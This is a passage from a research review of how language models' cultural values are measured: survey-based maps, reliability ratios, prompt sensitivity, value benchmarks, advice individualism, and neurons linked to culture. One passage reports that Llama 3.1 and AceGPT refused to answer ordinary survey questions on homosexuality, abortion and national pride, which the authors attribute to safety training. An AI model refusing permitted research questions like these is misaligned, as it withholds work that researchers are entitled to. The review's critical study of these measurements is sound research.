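In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to 146 WVS questions on 12 topics. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with more (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). Ten models each answered for every country under six prompts, which produced 60 artificial respondents per country.

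In a joint analysis of models and people, people had the highest average competence on five topics, including migration and social values. On some other topics, certain models agreed with the majority more closely than the average person did. This makes those models' answers typical, but it does not mean the models understand the country better than its inhabitants do.

They then estimated separate consensus answers for the people and the models. The table shows how often the two sets matched after rounding, and the difference in "variance explained", which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. A positive difference means that the models agreed with one another more than the people did.

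| Topic | Match, more diverse countries | Match, less diverse countries | Difference in agreement, more / less diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.17 / +0.18 |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.23 / +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.20 / +0.15 |
| Economic values | 28% | 32% | +0.14 / +0.08 |
| Ethical values and norms | 34% | 50% | −0.10 / −0.22 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.03 / −0.31 |

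On religion and corruption, the models' answers usually matched the human consensus but overstated how much people agree. On science and economics, their answers agreed with one another but mostly differed from the human ones. On ethical values, the topic closest to moral norms, their answers matched at most half of the human consensus and agreed with one another less than people's did. Ethnic diversity made little difference. After correction for multiple tests, the two groups of countries differed significantly only in the agreement measure for happiness and well-being.

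That last topic has more to do with poverty than with values, so it is odd to call it cultural. Its questions are about how often a household went without food, medicine or a cash income.

The finding that models exaggerate agreement also needs some caution, because the theory requires independent respondents. The 60 artificial ones come from ten models, five of them versions of Qwen, and each model answered six times with random variation switched off. A model will tend to agree with itself, which raises the measured agreement among the artificial respondents. More importantly, Pothugunta and Lalor do not report whether the people of each country passed the consensus test, so we don't know whether Germans, for example, agree enough about ethics to count as sharing a culture in that area.

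Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, applied the test, but to personas. They represented each of 20 countries by four descriptions based on WVS data, one for each of three age groups and one for the whole country. All 20 sets passed, although the personas split on about one moral dilemma in ten. Since a single model plays all four personas, the result shows that its simulated Vietnamese people, for example, mostly agree with one another, but real Vietnamese people might not.

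### Describing people by their values

Newer studies suggest that demographic traits describe a respondent poorly. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) turned people's answers to some WVS questions into short descriptions of their values, and had models predict how the population would answer others. This worked better than giving the models age, sex and education, especially for countries such as Ghana, but the simulated answers were still much less varied than real ones. The method also requires survey data from Ghanaians, so the results are little evidence of what the model had learned about Ghana. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) generated 93,312 personas from every combination of ten value-related variables. Their answers resembled those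 of human groups fairly well on average, but fewer than 60% of the comparisons were close, and when the model generated the personas' locations, most were in North America and Europe. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) prompted five models with 234 occupations and no country. Simulated auditors gave more secular answers than simulated dancers, but most answers stayed in the Western part of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

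Role-play may also understate how much information a model has about a country's values. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, telling GPT-5.4 to answer as if it came from a country brought its answers closer to the survey by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer brought them closer by 0.073. Prediction also worked better than role-play for Gemini and Qwen, but made no difference for Claude.

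## Chatbots on a map of world values, and whether their positions can be trusted

Tao and colleagues plotted five of OpenAI's models on the Inglehart–Welzel map among 107 countries and territories, and all five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Researchers who have since tried more models and more varied prompts found the same general lean, but also that a model's exact position can shift a lot for reasons that have little to do with culture.

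### From ten answers to a point

Ten answers determine a respondent's point on the map. The questions ask:

- how happy the person is
- whether most people can be trusted
- whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing
- whether the person has signed a petition or might do so
- how important God is in their life
- how justifiable homosexuality is
- how justifiable abortion is
- how proud they are of their nationality
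- which two of four aims their country should put first, such as maintaining order or protecting free speech
- which qualities children should learn at home, such as obedience or independence

The human answers came from the WVS and its European counterpart, which together supplied 393,536 responses from 2005 to 2022. Tao and colleagues standardised them so that each question had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the ten answers to two scores, which accounted for 39% of the variation between people. Most of the ways in which people's answers differ therefore don't appear on the map at all. The survey's official formula turns the scores into coordinates:

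x = 1.81 × first score + 0.38

y = 1.61 × second score − 0.01

A higher x means more self-expression, and a higher y means more secular values. A country's point is the average for its respondents. A model's point is calculated from its answers in the same way, and the straight-line distance between the two points measures how closely the model matches the country.

The models answered in English as an "average human being". GPT-3 got only one of the ten versions of the prompt because OpenAI withdrew the model during the study. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, with Andorra almost as close (0.21 units away) and the Netherlands next (0.45). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4 to Australia. Jordan was the farthest from all four, at 4.10 to 5.14 units away. All five models leaned strongly towards self-expression, but they differed more on the axis from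 traditional to secular values. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers and GPT-4-turbo more traditional ones, with no trend over time.

Comparing a model with a country is difficult partly because the country's point is an average, while Tao and colleagues set the models to give their single most likely answer. Suppose 60% of a country's people rate abortion at 10 out of 10 and the other 40% rate it at 1. The national average is 6.4. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly would still answer 10 every time, which would place it some distance from the country on the map.

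### What naming a country changed

Tao and colleagues then repeated the test with each country on the map named in the prompt. The table gives the average distance between a model's point and the country's:

| Model | No country named | Country named | Countries for which naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
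| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Without a country in the prompt, GPT-4o was no closer to the average country than GPT-3. The newer models did better only when the prompt named a country. The last column is a poor guide to how much naming the country helped. It improved GPT-3's match for more countries than GPT-4o's, but it shortened the average distance by only 0.28 for GPT-3, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o.

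For 29% of countries, naming the country failed to improve GPT-4o's match or made it worse. Its distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48, and from Luxembourg from 0.59 to 2.72. This is partly to be expected, since almost any change will move a model away from a country it already matches. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Taiwan started 2.40 units away and ended 3.94 away. With the country named, the average distance was still 1.57, about the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

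### Twelve models and three tones

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put the same ten questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They drew their map from the 88 countries with complete data. They kept the original neutral instructions and wrote ten friendly versions, which invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and ten blunt ones, which told it to answer directly and decisively.

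Nguyen and Ahmad could place only ten of the 12 models. Llama 3.1 refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 instructions. A version of AceGPT, the Arabic-adapted model that AlKhamissi and colleagues had tested, would not answer the question on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad blame safety training and expect refusals to become more common. If they are right, this is a serious problem for the map, because developers are training models to avoid the questions that best separate cultures.

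All ten models fell in the self-expression half of the map under the neutral instructions. The average country sits at about (0.38, −0.01) by the formula, while the model closest to the survival end, a small version of Google's Gemma, had an x of 0.88. If "average human being" is taken as a factual description, every model described someone who valued self-expression unusually highly.

However, the "self-expression half" is a much looser description than "near Finland". GPT-4o-mini landed at (6.05, −1.72) and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-3B at (1.81, 3.96), about 7 units apart. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, which Nguyen and Ahmad compare to the distance between actual countries, while Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the blunt tone pushed models further towards self-expression and secular values. (Nguyen and Ahmad scaled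 their map on country averages and Tao and colleagues on individual answers, so a unit may not be exactly the same distance in both studies.)

### Comparing noise with signal

To judge whether such instability matters, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation:

- σ_seed measures how much the answer varies when the model gets the same prompt ten times, with random variation switched on.
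- σ_prompt measures how much it varies across the 30 instructions.
- σ_culture measures how much the average answers of the different models vary.

For Mistral-7B on the importance of God, which uses a ten-point scale, the two kinds of noise are 2.26 and 3.74, and the signal is 1.90. The ratio of noise to signal is (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90, or 3.16. Adding the two kinds of noise is deliberately strict. Treating them as independent and taking the square root of the sum of their squares would lower the ratio to 2.30, and would bring some of the milder failures below 1.

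Refusals left 117 valid pairs of model and question, and the ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of them (42%):

| Model | Position (x, y) | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66, 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05, −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28, 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88, 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00, −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66, −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
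| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72, 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81, 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38, −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28, 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | 4 of 9 |

Claude scored well partly because Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary its random seed and recorded the noise from that source as 0. GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4o-mini, although they come from the same family and received the same treatment, so a larger model is not necessarily steadier. Answers were least reliable on abortion and most reliable on the qualities of children.

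A small change in wording can also make a question less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" to get round a refusal by AceGPT, and this was the noisiest of the ten questions. When they returned to the survey's original wording, the question's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

The name σ_culture is misleading, because it measures the spread between models, not how much human cultures differ. Suppose four models give average ratings of 9.8, 9.9, 10 and 10 for how justifiable homosexuality is. The spread between them is about 0.1, so a model whose own answers vary by 0.2 has a ratio of about 2 and fails the test, even though all four averages are far from that of a country that averages 2. Adding one model with very different answers would increase the spread and lower the other models' ratios, though their own answers would vary as much as before.

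A ratio above 1 therefore means that one cannot reliably tell a model from other models by asking the question once, though the model may still be distinguishable from a country such as Nigeria. The 42% figure casts doubt on rankings of chatbots by how secular they are, but much less on the claim that chatbots in general lean towards self-expression. To test that claim, the denominator should be the spread between countries.

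Even a low ratio does not necessarily mean that a model answers consistently. Claude's ratio on homosexuality is 0.57, which passes comfortably, although 25 of 29 alternative instructions produced a different rating from the first. The models differ so much on this question that Claude's inconsistency looks small by comparison.

Averaging over many prompts, as Tao and colleagues did, removes some of the noise, but not the effect of tone if all the prompts are written in the same one.

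### Does the lean come from the training text?

Tao and colleagues suggested that the lean toward self-expression might come from English prompts, unbalanced training text, or the values of a development team in the United States. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that it has less to do with the training text than with the test, which consists of ten questions in English. The three Qwen models were trained on a great deal of Chinese text but still landed on the self-expression side. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the middle of the scale, the model's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and no Arab country was close by.

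This is weak evidence against the training text as a cause. AceGPT's original training was mostly in English, and the model could easily have kept much of what it learned then. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked all the questions in English, so their results don't show how the Chinese and Arabic models would have answered in the languages they were built for.

Models from different countries can also lean the same way and still differ. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese model ErnieBot and concluded that they have distinct cultural perspectives.

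### Three assumptions behind the surveys

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already made a broader case against survey-based tests. They identified three assumptions that such tests rely on:

- **Stability.** Changes to the test that don't alter its meaning don't alter the result much.
- **Extrapolability.** A model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others.
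- **Steerability.** A prompt can make a model answer consistently and accurately from a particular culture's perspective. (Steering through a model's internal states is a different technique.)

They tested all three on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

To test whether the models' answers were stable, Khan and colleagues took 180 questions with four answer options from the WVS and Pew surveys. They reversed the order of the options, so that "very important" came last instead of first, and asked for either the number of the option or its text. All five models changed their answers significantly. For comparison, answers varied between 15 countries with a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than this, so reordering the options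 could move a model further than countries typically differ.

This is a problem for any study that uses a single format. But the study does not show how much people's answers would have shifted under the same changes, and the order of options also affects how people answer.

### Choosing between cover letters

A model might give unstable answers about its values and still behave consistently, so Khan and colleagues also tested a practical task. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters from technology job applications in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. There were 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then said which applicants they preferred, under several versions of the task:

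| What the researchers varied | Dimensions on which preferences shifted significantly |
|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or giving only the rating | 3 of 6 |
| A scale with four, five or six points | 5 of 6 |
| Answering as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 |

The significance tests are a better guide here than the effect sizes. For changes with two versions, the effect-size formula multiplies each version's average by its share of the sample, then subtracts one result from the other. Two versions with the same average but different numbers of ratings would therefore appear to differ.

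Khan and colleagues call these variations trivial, which is fair for the number of points on a scale but doubtful for some of the others. A job applicant and a hiring manager want different things from a cover letter, and, as Khan and colleagues point out, people judge options differently side by side than one at a time. The experiment shows that a single version of a hiring task is not enough to establish a model's cultural preferences, but it gives little idea of whether people would be more consistent.

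### Can one dimension predict the others?

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues split 65 countries among the five models. Each model answered Hofstede's 24 questions for its 13 countries, using a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues' simulated respondents. The researchers then clustered the countries, first on all six of Hofstede's dimensions and then on every smaller combination. They measured how closely the groupings matched, using a score that is near 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

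Clusters based on one or two dimensions matched those based on the full set little better than chance. The score passed 0.8 only with many more dimensions, which is unsurprising because by then the two groupings used almost the same data.

The human data showed much the same pattern, so this is not a defect specific to language models. If a country's individualism does little to predict its indulgence, there is no reason to expect a model's answers on one to predict its answers on the other. But the result does count against the common shortcut of concluding that a model matches a country such as Japan overall because it matches on two dimensions.

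### How far prompts can steer a model

The steerability test reused the 180 survey questions, with prompts telling the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. Khan and colleagues divided the average distance between models and human populations by the average distance between the human populations. The ratio was 6.14 with the adapted prompt and 1.94 with a prompt that a computer program had optimised on half the questions. They conclude that people in any of these countries are a better guide to people in another than a model instructed to imitate them.

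The comparison is harder on the models than it looks, because the human figures summarise whole countries, while a model picks one option per question. If a country's people were spread evenly over the four options, a real respondent would typically be about 0.37 from the national average, which is two or three times the typical difference between countries. By this standard, a randomly chosen Nigerian would also be a poor guide to Nigeria, so a ratio of 1.94 may not be unusual. A ratio of 6.14 is probably unusual, but a better prompt removed most of the excess, so it seems to reflect the prompt as much as the models.

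Tao and colleagues' more hopeful result is compatible with this one. They found that, for most countries, naming the country brought a model closer to that country's values than it was by default. Khan and colleagues found that the model was still not as close to the named country as other countries are.

### Allowing a model to be indifferent

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika's team had asked the model to choose between saving lives in different countries, and it had to pick one side each time.

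Khan and colleagues compared every pair of the same 11 countries on two scales. One had four points and no neutral option, and the other had a fifth point for "no preference". On the four-point scale, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

They take this to mean that the ranking came largely from the design of the test, which is partly right. Any report that GPT-4o ranks nationalities should add that it chooses a neutral answer when one is available. But a model with no tendency should choose at random when forced to choose, and the countries should come out roughly equal. They did not, so forced choices apparently reveal some tendency, even if it disappears when a neutral answer is available. Which result matters more depends on the use. The forced choices are more relevant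 to software that has to rank applications, for example, than to an adviser that can decline to take sides.

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans before running an experiment, as many social scientists do, and look for changes that would overturn the result. They do not claim that survey tests are worthless.

### An instrument designed for stability

Concrete questions might work better if the trouble is that survey questions are too abstract. For *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. Half the scenarios contrast sacred with secular values, and half contrast obedient with emancipative values. Both axes come from the same research tradition as the Inglehart–Welzel map. A model's score is the share of its choices that are secular or emancipative.

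The scenarios cover every combination of seven themes (such as family and work), four roles and eight narrower values (such as equality and scepticism). The four roles are advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf and judging another person's behaviour. Twenty models answered in English, at least 30 times per scenario. Eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a second temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

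Didenko and colleagues did not ask whether scores stay the same, but whether the models stay in the same order. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if several rankings are identical and averages 1/*m* if there are *m* random ones. It converts into the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings:

ρ = (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1).

Across the four roles, W on the emancipative axis was 0.740, so ρ is (4 × 0.740 − 1) / 3, or 0.65. Different roles use different scenarios, however, so even perfectly consistent models would not produce identical rankings. By shuffling scenarios between the roles, the researchers estimated that the highest correlation one could expect was 0.80. The table gives each correlation with its estimated ceiling:

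| What varied | Emancipative axis | Secular axis |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 (ceiling 1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
| Language | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Theme | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

All of these are better than chance. Temperature and written reasoning made little difference. The five models that the team tested with reasoning turned on gave the same answer 90% to 97% of the time. Language mattered less than in the team's earlier study, where changing the language often shifted a model's answers by more than the models differed. That study used short questions about attitudes, and the team attributes most of the improvement to using scenarios instead.

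The ranking is stable mainly at its ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. In the middle, the Russian model T-Lite moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis depending on its role.

The scores varied considerably with the role the models were given. On average, the models made secular or emancipative choices 80% of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour and 57% of the time when they acted as agents. DeepSeek v3.2's emancipative score varied by only 7 percentage points between roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 46. A company that tests a chatbot as an adviser and then deploys it as an agent may therefore get noticeably different values from the ones it measured.

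### How far this answers the objections

GYROval shows that a carefully built test can rank models consistently, at least at the extremes. But it has a large gap as a reply to Khan and colleagues, because Didenko and colleagues never varied the order of the options in the main experiment. Among the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option, that option came second in 129. The second option was also longer on average. A model that tends to pick second or longer options would therefore look consistently secular and emancipative, whatever the role, theme or language. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but the team did not keep the study's details.

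Other research suggests that this is a realistic possibility. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires, which compared pairs of scales with opposite wording. People who agree with one scale tend to disagree with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. For the language models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Such a habit is very stable but unrelated to values. A balanced set of scenarios, with the secular option first in half of them, would do much to settle the question for GYROval.

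The benchmark also has no human answers, so Didenko and colleagues rightly refuse to put its scores on a map of countries. The scores can show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes more emancipative choices than GPT-5, but not whether either model's choices resemble those of people in Finland or Jordan.

### Individualism in personal advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot what to do about their marriage than to ask it how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* tested such advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts described ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage without affection or a job abroad for an eldest child with ageing parents. They covered ten countries and seven languages, and produced 840 answers.

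Two other models rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The study compared each rating with a figure for the user's country, taken from a WVS question on a related topic and rescaled to the same range. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figure. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. By country, it was largest for Nigeria (+1.85). Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey figure (−0.43), which the study attributes to outdated stereotypes of a group-minded Japan.

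Compared with survey respondents, the models were most individualist about arranged marriage and women's careers after marriage. They were slightly more deferential than respondents only when the user wanted to challenge a manager.

The exact gaps deserve little trust because a rating of advice and an answer to a survey question are different kinds of quantity. The rescaling also gave some countries the most extreme score possible. Japan gets the maximum of 5 for four of the ten dilemmas, so the advice could only match that score or fall below it. Nigeria gets the minimum of 1 for both marriage dilemmas, so the advice could only match that score or be more individualist. The method therefore partly determines the results for these two countries. The stereotype explanation for Japan may be correct, but the data don't establish it.

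The ratings before subtraction are more informative. American users who wrote in English without naming their country got advice rated 4.23 on average. When users wrote in English and named their country, the average was 3.78 for Nigeria and 3.05 for India. The models adapted, and their advice for India ended up close to the middle of the scale, but their advice for the other countries stayed on the individualist side. The two models that produced the ratings may share the same leanings, and their ratings correlated at only 0.58. Raters from the countries concerned would be a better check.

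### The general lean and the exact position

The evidence for a general lean towards Western, individualist values holds up fairly well against these criticisms. GPT-4o was 4.10 units from Jordan, while the largest shift Nguyen and Ahmad got from a change of tone was 2.41 units. The lean appears in models from several countries, and in practical advice as well as survey answers. Users who wrote in their own language and named no country still got advice with an average rating of 3.94, so the lean isn't limited to English prompts.

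One model's exact position is less reliable. GPT-4o's distances from Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands differ by only a quarter of a unit, and most of the models Nguyen and Ahmad tested gave inconsistent answers to several of the ten questions. A slightly different prompt could easily make another country the closest, so there is no good reason to call GPT-4o's values specifically Finnish. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend that researchers report a range around each point and try at least one other tone.

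## Neurons and directions associated with culture inside the model

A chatbot's survey answers shift with the wording of a prompt or the order of the options, so some researchers look for culture in a model's internal states instead. In studies from 2025 and 2026, they found neurons and patterns of activity that differ between countries or languages. The researchers disagree about where in the model these are, and most of the studies tested food, customs and phrases more than values.

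### Layers, neurons and activations

A language model turns each token into a list of a few thousand numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part then works on each token's list separately.

The feed-forward part consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation for that token. The neuron multiplies its own fixed pattern by the activation and adds the result to the token's list. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that two of the studies below use, has 15,360 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 737,280 in total.

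### Neurons that are active for one culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that are active on text from one culture and mostly inactive on text from others. They adapted a method that Tang and colleagues had used in 2024 to find neurons tied to particular languages. First they ran text from each culture through a model and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. They then divided a neuron's rates by their sum, so that the resulting shares *p* add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

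H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is low when most of a neuron's activity falls on one culture. Suppose there are four cultures, and a neuron is active on 40% of the tokens from the first and 2% of the tokens from each of the others. Dividing each rate by the sum of all four gives shares of about 0.87, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, and the entropy is about 0.53. A neuron equally active on all four cultures would have the maximum entropy, ln 4, or about 1.39. The first neuron's entropy is well below that, so the neuron counts as specific to the first culture.

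There is no natural cut-off, so Namazifard and Galke took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Because this share is fixed, the method will return thousands of "culture neurons" for almost any large model and any set of texts, even texts sorted into groups at random. Evidence that the model represents culture therefore has to come from the effects of interfering with these neurons, not from how many the method finds.

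The texts came from 69 existing datasets in six languages (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian), with each language standing for one culture. They total 85.2 million tokens and include proverbs, idioms, fairy tales, poetry, slang, dialects and collections of social norms. Namazifard and Galke also turned World Values Survey items into statements such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life). By their description, they treated each possible answer as a separate cultural statement, so the German texts probably also include a statement that family is unimportant. A neuron that is active on both statements may respond to the topic of family or to German, but its activity isn't evidence of what Germans value.

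### Separating culture from language

A neuron that responds to Persian spelling will also be much more active on the Persian texts than on the others. To remove such neurons, Namazifard and Galke repeated the procedure on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language. They then dropped each culture's neurons that were also specific to its language. On average, 56.7% remained, and they call these "pure" culture neurons.

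This subtraction may fail to remove many language neurons. Wikipedia articles share a similar style, while the cultural texts include slang, dialect and dialogue. A neuron that is active on informal German but not on encyclopedia articles would be counted as purely cultural. So would a neuron that narrowly missed the 1% cut-off for language.

Namazifard and Galke tested four models without post-training: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Most of the neurons they found were in the upper layers, near the output. They switched neurons off by setting their activations to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the next token badly. Switching off one culture's neurons made the model noticeably worse at predicting that culture's texts but barely affected its predictions of other cultures' texts. In Llama 3.1, the pure neurons accounted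 for about 76% of this effect. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

The neurons clearly matter for predicting these texts. But switching off neurons that help to produce Persian should also raise perplexity on Persian text, so the rise does not show that the model has lost any knowledge of Iranian customs or values. Namazifard and Galke acknowledge that more behavioural tests are needed.

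They also report finding no generic culture neurons, shared by all six cultures, and conclude that cultural representations are highly specific. But their method could hardly have found any, because a neuron that is equally active on all six cultures has the highest possible entropy, and the selection excludes such neurons.

### Neurons that affect the answer

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) argues that activity alone is a misleading guide to which neurons matter for culture. Nearly every word of a Persian text is Persian, but only a few words in a text about Iran may be culturally informative, so averaging activations over all the words can hide the relevant neurons. Counting how often an activation is above zero also ignores negative activations, which can carry information. And a neuron can respond to words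 about a culture without influencing the model's output about it.

Their method, CULNIG, scores neurons by their effect on answers. If *n* is a neuron's activation and P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the score is

score = n × ∂P/∂n.

The second factor is the rate at which P changes with the activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, and P rises by 0.002 per unit of activation. The score is 0.006, so switching the neuron off should lower the probability of the correct answer by roughly 0.6 percentage points. A very active neuron with no influence on the answer scores 0. The formula is only an approximation, but it scores every neuron in one run, whereas switching them off one at a time would take about a million runs.

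The questions came from BLEnD, a benchmark about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. One asks whether a common snack for British preschool children is a cookie, egg, fruit or jelly. Yamamoto and colleagues used questions about food, work and sport to find the neurons, and kept those about education, family and holidays for testing. They also took two precautions:

- They subtracted each neuron's score on a version with the question deleted and only the options left. This removes neurons that merely help with multiple-choice tests.
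- They discarded neurons that scored highly on simple reading exercises in which the answer is a country named in the passage. This removes neurons that merely respond to country names.

In Gemma 3 12B, this left 8,087 neurons that helped with questions about many countries, fewer than 1% of those examined. Yamamoto and colleagues switched these neurons off and repeated the tests, and did the same in five other post-trained models. The table gives scores before and after for four of the six models. In the values test, a model predicts the most common answer to WVS questions in a given country.

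| Model | Everyday knowledge | Values | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 → 37.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 | 79.7 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 → 32.2 | 64.1 → 51.7 | 76.7 → 52.0 |
| phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 | 65.0 → 66.5 | 80.4 → 70.6 |
| Falcon3 10B | 58.0 → 35.5 | 58.0 → 59.2 | 79.7 → 71.9 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 49.9 | 20.0 |

With the identified neurons switched off, all six models lost most of their advantage over guessing on questions about everyday knowledge, even though these questions covered different subjects from those used to find the neurons. Switching off random neurons had a much smaller effect. The models also did worse when asked for short answers in local languages, so the result is not limited to English or to multiple choice.

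The results for values are much weaker. Switching off the culture neurons hurt only three of the six models significantly more than switching off random neurons, and phi-4 and Falcon3 did slightly better than before. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture a broad understanding of culture that includes values. For half the models, the evidence supports a narrower claim about knowledge of customs. In Llama, the neurons are also not very specific to culture, since switching them off lowered its common-sense score by almost 25 points. Yamamoto and colleagues note that the common-sense test contains some cultural questions, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular, but these can hardly explain such a large fall.

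### Neurons for individual countries

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to each of eight countries. Switching off the Mexican neurons reduced scores for Mexico more than for almost any other culture. Spain was the next most affected, which they take as evidence that historically or geographically related cultures tend to share neurons. Their full results support this less clearly. Averaged over the six models, switching off the Mexican neurons affected Indonesia nearly as much as Spain. Switching off the Chinese neurons reduced scores for Spain far more than for South Korea.

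The top neuron for Iran helped with only 38% of the questions about Iran that the model answered confidently, and it also helped with some about Azerbaijan. This suggests that individual neurons hold particular pieces of knowledge, and that none controls the model's knowledge of Iranian culture as a whole. The country neurons showed no clear pattern on etiquette questions.

### Why the two methods disagree

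The CULNIG neurons are mostly in the lower and middle layers, whereas Namazifard and Galke found theirs in the upper ones. To investigate this difference, Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the entropy method on Gemma 3 12B. After they subtracted the language neurons, only 60 of 412 culture neurons remained for Danish and 80 of 477 for German. Two thirds of these remaining "pure" neurons, counted across all cultures, were for Chinese. Switching off the pure neurons had little effect on perplexity, and switching off either the pure neurons or the full set of culture neurons did not significantly change scores on cultural questions.

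Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the supposed culture neurons are really language neurons. This would fit other research suggesting that models convert different languages into a shared form in the early layers, process the meaning in the middle layers and convert it back into the output language near the end. Neurons near the output would then be involved more in choosing Danish words than in representing knowledge about Denmark.

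The replication is not decisive because it used the post-trained version of Gemma, while the original study used the version without post-training, and other settings may also have differed. The cultural questions were in English, so they would be a poor test of neurons that matter for Danish text. Still, CULNIG is the better method for finding cultural knowledge because it selects neurons by their effect on answers and tests them on new questions.

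### Training a classifier on internal states

Information about culture might also be spread over many neurons, none of which stands out by itself. To test for this, a researcher can run labelled texts through a model, save the internal states and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from those states. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the states contain information about the label.

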